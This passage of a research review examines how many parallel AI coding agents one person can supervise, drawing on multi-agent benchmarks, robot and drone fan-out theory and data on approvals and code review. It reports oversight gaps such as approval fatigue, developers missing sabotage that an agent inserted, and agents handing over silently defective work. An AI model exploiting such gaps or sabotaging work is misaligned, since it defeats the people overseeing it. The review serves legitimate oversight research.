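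Each agent generally passed the tests for its own request, so both would look productive in a log. Letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The experiment represents two developers, each with an agent, but a user who opens two threads on one project can run into the same conflict. Separate worktrees don't prevent it, because the changes still have to work together after the merge.

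### Comparisons of one agent with several

Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system shaped much of the later debate. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* recounts Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the system's performance. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. It reported that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. If using more tokens explains most of the gain, a single agent using the same number of tokens might do just as well, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount of computing.

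Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to do this in 260 configurations. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with a single agent and with four ways of organising up to four agents. Averaged over all the tasks and designs, using several agents changed performance by −0.3%, but the average conceals very large differences:

- **Financial analysis:** an orchestrator with subagents raised the score from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. The agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations separately.
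- **Planning in the game Minecraft:** every multi-agent design did worse, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned separate agents to the recipe and the inventory, although the recipe took one quick lookup and every agent could already see the inventory.
- **Fixing software bugs:** every multi-agent design did slightly worse, by 2% to 15%, on a sample of only 20 tasks per configuration.

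Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams then had little left to gain but still had the overhead of coordination.

The computing budgets were not fully equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and the average reasoning tokens, but describe no enforced token limit for each run. Single agents took 7.2 steps on average, while teams with an orchestrator took 27.7, so some of the teams' gain in financial analysis may come from extra computing. The difference also makes the planning result stronger evidence against teams, since they did worse despite taking more steps.

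Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, using equal budgets of reasoning tokens, on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 reasoning tokens, it averaged 39.0% correct, against 38.0% for two agents that debated.

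They also give a theoretical reason. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents write from $C$ and pass to one another. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that used its whole context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as one that relied on summaries. Real models often miss facts in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect several agents to become competitive there. The inequality also assumes that the messages come only from $C$. Subagents that search the web or run tests bring in new information, so the argument doesn't rule out gains from them.

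*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* has more recent evidence on coding, from 30 randomly chosen tasks in each of two benchmarks where agents build whole software projects. NL2Repo supplies only a written specification, while ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the program to rebuild. A main agent could run up to 20 subagents at once and typically started seven to ten. Scores are the percentage of hidden tests passed.

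| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With subagents | Cost relative to single agent | Elapsed time, single agent and with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times | 27 and 19 minutes |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times | 39 and 40 minutes |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times | 18 and 24 minutes |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times | 61 and 52 minutes |

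Subagents raised the score every time, but with GPT-5.6 Sol a single agent did as well or better for the same money. The gains are also small compared with the random variation between runs. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, and one task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points gained with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because they checked more of the work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they added 8.8 points on sixteen hard tasks and raised the cost by 275%. Giving a single agent a one-sentence instruction to start by examining the original program added 6.7 points and raised the cost by 50%. Much of the subagents' benefit therefore came from checks that a single agent could do by itself.

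In other cases, extra agents clearly help. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) had agents explore simulated environments to write a program that makes toast. Four Claude Code agents reached a score of 92.2 in 4.9 hours, while a single agent scored 63.3 in 13.7 hours. If all four ran throughout, they used 19.6 agent-hours, 43% more than the single agent, and wrote a much better program. Two Codex agents matched a single agent's score in 9.2 hours instead of 14.2. On the same assumption, they used 18.4 agent-hours, 30% more than the single agent, for the same result. Finishing five hours sooner may well have been worth the additional runtime, but a count of agent-hours would record that runtime as extra work.

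### OpenAI's estimates of task size

OpenAI has also estimated human-equivalent time for requests that people send to Codex. In May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request that OpenAI estimated at more than 30 minutes of human work. For requests estimated at more than eight hours, the share was 25.6%, up from 2.1% in December 2025. These figures suggest that people are giving agents larger tasks, which runtime alone can't show.

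GPT-5 mini, a small model, produced the estimates by reading the conversations and judging how long an experienced person would need. The sample was 0.1% of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 programming-competition problems, where its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That suggests the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, but short puzzles are a weak test of whether it can recognise an eight-hour project. OpenAI calls the thresholds directional rather than exact.

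Each percentage is also a share of users, not requests. Someone who sends one eight-hour request and 200 trivial ones counts the same as someone who sends only eight-hour requests. The share can therefore rise because people send more requests, even if the typical request stays the same size. If one request in 200 is an eight-hour request, a user who sends ten requests a month has about a 5% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends sixty has about a 26% chance. OpenAI's figures don't separate larger requests from more frequent use.

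The model estimated how long the requested work would take a person, whether or not the agent finished it or the user kept the result. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* nevertheless describes the 70.2% of users who passed the one-hour threshold as having made a request "estimated to save more than an hour of human work". Calculating the time saved would also require knowing whether the agent succeeded and how long the user spent instructing it and checking the result.

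### Agent-hours as a measure of exposure

Summed agent-hours measure exposure, the time agents could act, whether or not their actions were useful. In the bug example, all four agents could run commands and edit files for 30 minutes, so exposure was two agent-hours, although the work done was one fix. The three agents whose fixes the user closed had as much opportunity to delete data or leak a password as the one whose fix the user merged.

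Four similar agents may produce far less than four times the useful work of one because they duplicate each other's work. But if each has the same rate of harm per hour, the expected number of incidents is still four times as high. The agents' similarity only makes incidents more likely to happen in groups.

Because the rate of harm varies with what agents are allowed to do, a company that wants to estimate its risk should add up agent-hours separately for each level of access. It should include runs whose results nobody used, because rejecting a result doesn't undo what the agent did during the run. If one of the three rejected agents changed a shared database while testing its fix, that change remains after the user closes the proposal.

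## How many agents one person can supervise

Every agent eventually needs a person to answer a question, approve a step or check the result. The number of agents one person can supervise therefore depends on how long each agent can work alone and how much attention it needs afterwards. Roboticists developed the theory in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. There is much less comparable evidence on AI agents, and it is recent.

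### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as the expected time that a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the person then needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can manage. For identical robots that work independently of one another, it is at most

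$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

where $NT$ is neglect time and $IT$ is interaction time. The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works alone, and the "plus one" is the first robot.

Suppose an AI agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. During those 20 minutes, the user can attend to five other agents for 4 minutes each, so the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. With a seventh agent, a full round would take 28 minutes, and each agent would be idle for 4 of those minutes.

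Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the same formula from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, $IT/(IT + NT)$. Fan-out is the reciprocal of that share. In the example the share is 4/24, or one sixth, so fan-out is six. They write "interaction effort" instead of interaction time, because most of the effort is thinking, which is hard to time.

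The formula in Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, differs slightly. They divide a robot's activity time, the average time it makes progress after a command, by the interaction time. Activity time includes any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If $O$ is that part as a share of the interaction, then

$$FO = \frac{O \cdot IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + O$$

The "plus one" is therefore correct only if the robot works throughout the interaction, as a car does while the driver steers. An AI agent usually stops at the end of a turn and waits while the user reads, so $O$ is zero and the example gives five agents instead of six. The user still has six agents in rotation, but only five are working at any moment while the other waits for its next instruction. A user with a measured concurrency of five may therefore already be fully occupied.

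Fan-out also depends on how good the work has to be. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher performance threshold means a shorter neglect time. A user who wants a rough prototype might leave an agent alone for an hour, which gives a fan-out of 16. The same user might check changes to a payment system every ten minutes, which gives a fan-out of 3.5.

For robots that differ, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test. A group is manageable only if each robot can work alone for long enough to let the person attend to all the others:

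$$NT_i \geq \sum_{j \neq i} IT_j$$

The six agents in the example barely pass, because the other five need 20 minutes in total. If one of the six could work alone for only ten minutes, the group would fail the test, even though the other five were as independent as before.

### Waiting for the person

These formulas assume that the person turns to each agent the moment it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles, and identified three kinds of waiting. A drone waits while the operator decides what to do about it, while the operator is busy with another drone, and while the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Interaction time already includes the first kind. Cummings and Mitchell add the other two to the formula as $WT$:

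$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each agent in the example also loses 2 minutes per cycle, the fan-out falls from 6 to 20/(4 + 2) + 1, or about 4.3. The effect would be the same if the supervisor spent those 2 minutes remembering what the agent was doing, although Cummings and Mitchell would count that as interaction time.

The result is meant as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction of the exact number. It treats queues crudely. If agent A waits because the user is busy with agent B, the wait takes no attention beyond what B already receives. Minutes lost to inattention or to regaining context are worse, because no agent benefits from them.

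Queueing theory, the study of waiting lines, accounts better for the time spent in line. In one of its standard models, a single repairer looks after several machines, each of which runs for a while, breaks down and waits to be repaired. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies the approach to an operator with a team of air, surface and underwater vehicles.

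To apply the repairer model to $N$ agents, let the time each agent works alone and the attention it then needs vary randomly (with exponential distributions) around the averages $NT$ and $IT$. The share of time in which the user has nothing to do is

$$P_0 = \left[\sum_{k=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\left(\frac{IT}{NT}\right)^k\right]^{-1}$$

and the average time an agent waits before the user turns to it is

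$$W = \frac{N \cdot IT}{1 - P_0} - NT - IT$$

With averages of 20 minutes alone and 4 minutes of attention, the results are:

| Agents in rotation | Share of time the user is busy | Average wait | Average number of agents working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |

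If requests came at regular intervals, four agents would never have to wait, because one would stop every six minutes and the user would answer it in four. When requests come at random, two agents sometimes stop within a minute of each other, and the second has to wait even if the user was idle earlier. Four agents therefore wait an average of 2.6 minutes per request, although the user has nothing to do 40% of the time.

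Each additional agent helps less than the last, because the average number at work cannot exceed $NT/IT$, which is five here. Going from six agents to eight nearly doubles the average wait and raises the average number at work by only about 0.6.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, five agents are enough to exceed that level, though the basic formula allows six.

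An AI agent that has stopped to ask a question usually loses only time, while a neglected drone may fly into a threat area. A user with many cheap agents may therefore reasonably let them wait.

### Experiments with several vehicles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy targets on a schedule. They did this in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and the other with 13. Each participant had one of four levels of computer support. The lowest was a table of times, and the highest armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

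Operators' failure to notice problems caused most of the waiting time, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including waits lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36%, with the most automated system, and 67%. Operators struggled most with a system that highlighted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, because they spent so long improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each system, so the comparison between systems is weak.

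Olsen and Wood measured fan-out directly. Groups of eight people competed in a series of races for cash prizes, with each person steering simulated robots through a maze to find ten hidden targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood used the average number of robots moving as the measure of fan-out.

| How the robot handled obstacles | Harder maze | Easier maze | Harder maze, smaller display |
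|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at them | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounced off them | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planned a path around those nearby | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The number of robots one person could supervise thus varied more than eightfold with the robot, the task and the screen. These results come from motivated people in short races. Olsen and Wood switched to races because some of their earlier paid participants had made little effort.

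When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 because they reached the next obstacle sooner. Faster agents would also have a lower fan-out. If the agent in the example worked 2.5 times as fast, it would need attention after 8 minutes instead of 20, and its fan-out would drop from 6 to 3. The user would have two agents working at a time instead of five but would get through the same amount of work, so a lower fan-out does not always mean that less work gets done.

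Olsen and Wood also found indirect evidence that switching between robots takes effort. They divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps should take longer with more robots. In the speed test, the estimated effort per interaction was almost 40% higher with 4.44 active robots than with 1.62.

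Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared earlier experiments and found that the most vehicles one person could handle ranged from 1 to 12. Operators who had to navigate the vehicles themselves managed 1 or 2. With automated flight, help with navigation and a computer that proposed actions for approval, they managed 4 or 5. They managed 8 to 12 only when automation took over most of the navigation or acted unless the operator objected.

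Most of these experiments relied on experts to judge whether control was good enough. One instead used a measure that included fuel use, missed targets and delays. Its researchers used tests with people and a computer model to predict that performance would be best with two to four drones and significantly worse beyond about five. The figure of 12 doesn't contradict this, because it came from missiles that needed only high-level direction.

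### What people can manage with AI agents

The best-measured results on AI agents come from the controlled study in *ParallelPilot*. Sixteen developers worked on two small projects of six tasks each, with 20 minutes per project. They used ordinary coding agents for one project and added a planning tool and dashboard for the other. With the added tools, the average peak number of parallel agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute.

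That suggests that better tools can let a person run more agents, much as a larger display did with robots. But the developers didn't have to review code or merge changes, so the study left out much of the normal interaction time. They also didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

The study can't show where returns begin to fall, because developers chose how many agents to run. In an experiment Olsen and Goodrich describe, researchers would instead assign people different numbers of robots, or agents, and find the point where adding another no longer improves the result. This takes many trials, because people and tasks vary.

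Self-reported numbers are somewhat similar. The developers in *ParallelPilot* said they would be comfortable supervising an average of 2.56 agents after using the ordinary setup and 4.00 after using the dashboard. In separate interviews with 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, eight said three sessions at once was typical. The most any of them had run in an ordinary setup was eight sessions, though one used a cloud service to spread small, isolated issues across 20.

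These numbers are close to the air-defence prediction of two to four drones, but the match may be a coincidence. The drone figure is the number that minimises a cost function, while the developers were describing what they usually did and were comfortable with.

All 14 interviewees found coordination and monitoring a burden. One said that by the time they returned to the first session, they could no longer remember or find what they had asked the agent to do. Before the controlled study, 14 of the 16 developers said that switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 11 had missed changes in an agent's status. Like the drone operators, they described trouble regaining context and noticing changes.

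None of these studies measured how many minutes an operator loses with each switch. Cummings and Mitchell tracked operators' cursors to try to separate reorientation from the rest of the interaction, but couldn't tell when an operator had finished reorienting.

A much larger survey covers fatigue. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, use that term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. They surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for Boston Consulting Group. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the average scores for self-rated productivity on a scale from 1 to 5:

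| AI tools used at once | Self-rated productivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 or more | 3.7 |

People who used four or more tools rated their own productivity almost as high as people who used two did, and well above the ratings of people who used one, so Fortune's (2026) report that productivity "plummeted" with four or more tools is too strong.

The survey also counted tools rather than agents, so its peak at three tools does not measure fan-out. Someone who runs ten agents in Codex is using one tool, fewer than someone who switches between four chatbots. And people who use many tools may have different jobs from those who use one.

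The Decoder reports on a survey in which workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight spent 14% more mental effort, had 12% more mental fatigue and experienced 19% more information overload. The survey can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue, since demanding jobs may involve more of both. About one in seven AI users reported "brain fry", which Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, says goes away when people take a break. Isarta adds that AI use did not appear to predict more burnout.

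Some heavy users describe a different strain. Quentin Rousseau, a technology executive quoted in Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, compared ordinary hard work to a marathon and managing agents to a television series that keeps you up all night.

The fan-out formula treats interaction time as constant, so it doesn't account for fatigue. A tired user may need six minutes in the afternoon for a review that took four in the morning. With the same agents and tasks, the fan-out would then fall from 6 to about 4.3.

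### What an orchestrator changes

An orchestrator handles many of the requests that would otherwise reach the user, so it and its subagents behave like one agent with a long neglect time.

Suppose an orchestrator keeps five subagents busy for an hour and then presents one report. If the user can review it in 4 minutes, the fan-out is 60/4 + 1 = 16 orchestrators. At any moment, 15 of them would be working, running 75 subagents in total.

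But each report covers 300 agent-minutes of work, compared with 20 for a single agent in the earlier example. If the user still spends one minute checking every five agent-minutes, a review takes an hour. The fan-out is then only two orchestrators, with one group working while the user reviews the other's work. Five subagents work at a time, the same number of agents the user could keep working without orchestrators.

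In general, if $m$ agents work in each group, the average number working at once is at most

$$\frac{m \cdot NT}{IT}$$

which is agent time divided by the attention it needs. An orchestrator raises this number only if the user can spend less attention on each agent-minute. In the example hour from the first section, the ratio was 14.2, so a user who kept up that pace could have about 14 agents working. But 14.2 reflects the attention the user gave, and the work may have needed more.

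Agents can reduce the need for human attention by checking one another. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), some developers assigned agents to detect when another agent was stuck and help it, which would shorten waits that people don't notice. Others had one agent send another's work back until it was clean. A developer with automatic checks described "reviewing something that's already been checked for obvious mistakes".

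A formula from Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, shows how much such checks could help. Let $s$ be the share of results that agents get right on their own, $c$ the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and $q$ the required share of correct results. The reviewer must then look at a share of the results equal to at least

$$\frac{q - s}{(1 - s)\,c}$$

In Azevedo's example, agents get 55% of results right, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the results they review, and the target is 80% right. The reviewer therefore has to review 85% of the results. If checks by other agents raised the share of correct results before review to 75%, the reviewer would need to review only 31%. Someone who can review ten results a day could then supervise agents that produce about 32 a day instead of about 12.

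The gain shrinks if the remaining errors are harder to find. If the reviewer caught only 40% of them, the required share would be 50%, and the same person could handle 20 results a day. These figures are theoretical, but they show why fewer errors don't necessarily mean proportionally less review.

Good automation can also make people check less than they should. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a drone experiment in which operators got used to accepting the computer's usually correct proposals and attacked more things that weren't targets. They also report that a US Patriot missile system in Iraq, which gave operators about 15 seconds to veto its decisions, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

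### Where the robot model breaks down

The basic formula implies that fan-out nearly doubles when agents can work alone for twice as long. If each agent needs 4 minutes of attention, increasing its time alone from 20 to 40 minutes raises fan-out from 6 to 11. This assumes that longer runs take no longer to check. If a review instead takes 2 minutes plus a minute for every ten minutes of the run, fan-out rises to only 7.7 at 40 minutes and 9 at 80 minutes, and it always stays below 11. If doubling the run from 20 to 40 minutes quadrupled the review time, perhaps because later steps depended on earlier ones in complicated ways, fan-out would fall from 6 to 3.5.

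Olsen and Goodrich recognised that the time a robot can work alone is connected to the time its user must spend on it. They imagined a robot that could work alone for a long time but needed such elaborate instructions that the user gained nothing. How review time grows as an AI agent runs for longer is still unclear. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly delegated small tasks, which made the results easier to review, and the study leaves longer tasks to future research.

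The formula also covers only one person's time. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), code changes proposed by GitHub's Copilot agent each took several human reviews. A developer who passes these reviews to colleagues can start more agents, but the team may not be able to supervise any more than before.

Agents that work on the same program lack the independence that both the basic formula and its queueing version require. Eleven of the 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* divided up their code or tasks to keep agents from touching each other's work. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. When changes overlap, the interaction time for one agent depends on what the others have done.

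A more serious problem is that an agent may not signal that it needs help. The robots in the maze stopped moving when they were stuck, but an agent that misunderstands its task can keep working and hand over something that looks finished. Suppose it goes wrong after 10 minutes but runs for 20. The true neglect time is 10 minutes and the fan-out is 3.5, but a user who treats the full 20 minutes as neglect time will plan for six agents.

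Olsen and Wood had a milder version of this problem. They first measured neglect time by letting robots run until they stopped, but the results were too high because, in practice, users often saw a robot heading for a dead end and stepped in early. A person supervising an agent that is changing code may not be able to see the dead end coming.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work could contain silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Cummings and Mitchell could time how long a problem went unnoticed in a simulation, but when a user accepts a defective result and moves on, that period has no recorded end.

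Fatigue can also make fan-out look higher. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and that long use of automation erodes the skills they need for oversight. In a log, this would appear as a shorter interaction time. If the user in the example began approving each agent's work after one minute instead of four, the formula would give a fan-out of 21, even though the user would be supervising each agent less.

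## What people actually check when many agents run

In the example hour, the user's twelve minutes of attention are enough to watch at most 7% of the 170 agent-minutes of work as it happens. The true share is probably lower, because the user spends some of that time writing instructions and reading the output of agents that have already stopped.

Some people conclude from numbers like this that running agents in parallel weakens oversight, because the user has to divide the same amount of attention among more agents. Others think oversight changes form, with people reviewing results and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. Anthropic takes this second position and describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

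The 7% figure doesn't settle the disagreement, because a person can check work without watching it happen. Suppose the user spends all twelve minutes reviewing finished work, four minutes per thread. A's result covers 100 agent-minutes because it includes the work of three subagents. B's covers 40 and C's covers 30. The user has then looked at the product of all 170 agent-minutes without watching any of them.

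But four minutes is very little time for 100 agent-minutes of work. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. That takes about ten minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the adult reading speed that *ParallelPilot* uses. Three such turns would take half an hour, even without the subagents' output. Code is even harder to keep up with. *ParallelPilot* cites an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40.

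Users who run several agents therefore have to choose what to read. To judge their oversight, we need to know what they read and whether they catch the errors that matter.

### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code users can replace the default approval of each action with full auto-approval. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

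Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and watch for trouble. That is plausible, but the product's design explains part of the pattern. A new user who must approve each command can stop the agent by refusing, so has less need to interrupt it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions aren't corrections. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they correct or inform Claude mid-turn in only about 3% of turns.

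Manual approvals are weak evidence of checking too, because people tire of giving them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for permission requests at 93%. The record of an approval is the same whether the user checked the request and found nothing wrong or clicked without reading it.

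Auto mode replaces most approval requests with automatic checks. Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval requests, which he thinks clearly won't produce safe behaviour, but he notes that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. If people gave many of their approvals without really checking, they lose little oversight by giving them up, but they do lose the chance to refuse an irreversible action before it happens.

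As users gain experience, they can interrupt more often per turn but less often per hour of agent work. For example, if a new user's turns last one minute and the user interrupts 5% of them, that is three interruptions per agent-hour. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of four-minute turns would interrupt only 1.35 times per agent-hour.

Anthropic's figures for its public API are harder to interpret. The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound, partly because a transcript can contain a person's words when nobody is steering the agent. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads text written by people who aren't supervising it.

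### Corrections after the agent stops

People correct agents far more often after a turn than during it. In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7%, users pushed back afterwards, meaning that their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Together the two cover 50.2% of turns. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

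This is good evidence that people look at results. The pushback rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, so users who let the agent write nearly all the code were not just accepting whatever it produced. However, a language model classified the messages, and the developers were early adopters.

Users can correct agents often and still miss important problems. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by humans alone. Users pushed back about as often in the sessions that produced the riskier code as in other sessions.

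A rate per turn also gives short and long turns equal weight. The median Claude Code turn in these data lasted about 20 seconds, far less than the longest turns. If users mostly corrected short turns, they could correct half of all turns and still leave most agent time unexamined.

OpenAI's September post covers larger tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. As Jungco correctly reports, the hours are an estimate of how long the task would take a person, so the figure can't be converted into interventions per agent-hour.

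The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any that failed because nobody noticed the agent going wrong. OpenAI presents the interventions as a sign that agents still need a lot of steering, and they also show that people followed many of these larger tasks closely enough to step in. In the same post, OpenAI reports how many researchers run four or more agents, but not whether those researchers intervene less.

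Some oversight happens before an agent starts. Anthropic estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions but only 20% of the execution decisions. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits on agents in advance and worked out plans with them, as well as monitoring runs and reviewing results. A count of the minutes a user spends watching agents leaves out ten minutes spent writing a precise plan, even though that plan shapes all the work that follows.

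The same developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the results. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers also assumed an agent would do what its plan described. Both shortcuts save time, which appeals to someone with several agents waiting, but they miss problems that the tests or the plan leave out.

### Code merged without human review

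Software projects keep a public record of some of this checking. A developer or agent usually proposes a change as a pull request, which others can comment on before someone merges it into the program. Researchers can count how many pull requests had a human reviewer.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Of those that agents wrote, 61% had no recorded review, though much of that figure reflects which projects use agents. The last column below combines the paper's counts of pull requests reviewed only by humans and by both humans and AI.

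| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61% | 16% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds of author | 9,616 | 29% | 30% |
| By humans, the same projects | 5,574 | 35% | 31% |

Within the same projects, humans reviewed agents' work about as often as other people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Most other comments counted as human review, even if they said only "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me). The data also include pull requests that nobody merged, so the 61% isn't the share of unreviewed code that entered a program.

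Two other studies cover only merged changes, and their results seem to conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human authors. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. Human review rates in that study varied widely between products, at 33% for Claude Code and 88% for Cursor, but the sample averaged fewer than forty pull requests per product.

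The studies' results probably differ in part because the studies differ in whom they count as reviewers. Amplifying excludes reviews by the pull request's author. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent; the comparable figure for humans' pull requests was 21.5%. They warn that the rate of independent review is higher or lower for agents' work than for humans' depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

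A developer who reads the code their agent wrote is supervising it and should count as a human check, even if no second person reviews the code. But a developer with six other agents waiting may read less carefully, and counting reviewers doesn't measure that.

Review records can understate or overstate how much people check. A developer may read a change on their own computer and leave no trace on GitHub. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents acted through people's accounts, which makes it harder to tell from an approval whether a person made the decision.

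Evidence conflicts on how thorough reviewers are. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect more care or more defects. Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. That result and the rise in review rates could both be true if people review more changes but check each one less carefully.

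People can also review a change and miss a serious problem. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents, and 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common cause was minimal review of the code. Deliberate sabotage is an unusually hard test, but these developers were not also supervising several agents.

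### Agents that check other agents

If agents could check one another reliably, it would matter less that people see only a small share of the work. Companies already use agents to check other agents' work. Codex reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI. *Who Approved This?* reports that review agents at Anthropic comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether teams of agents take as much care over safety as a single agent with the same model. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

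No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the lowest possible average was $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

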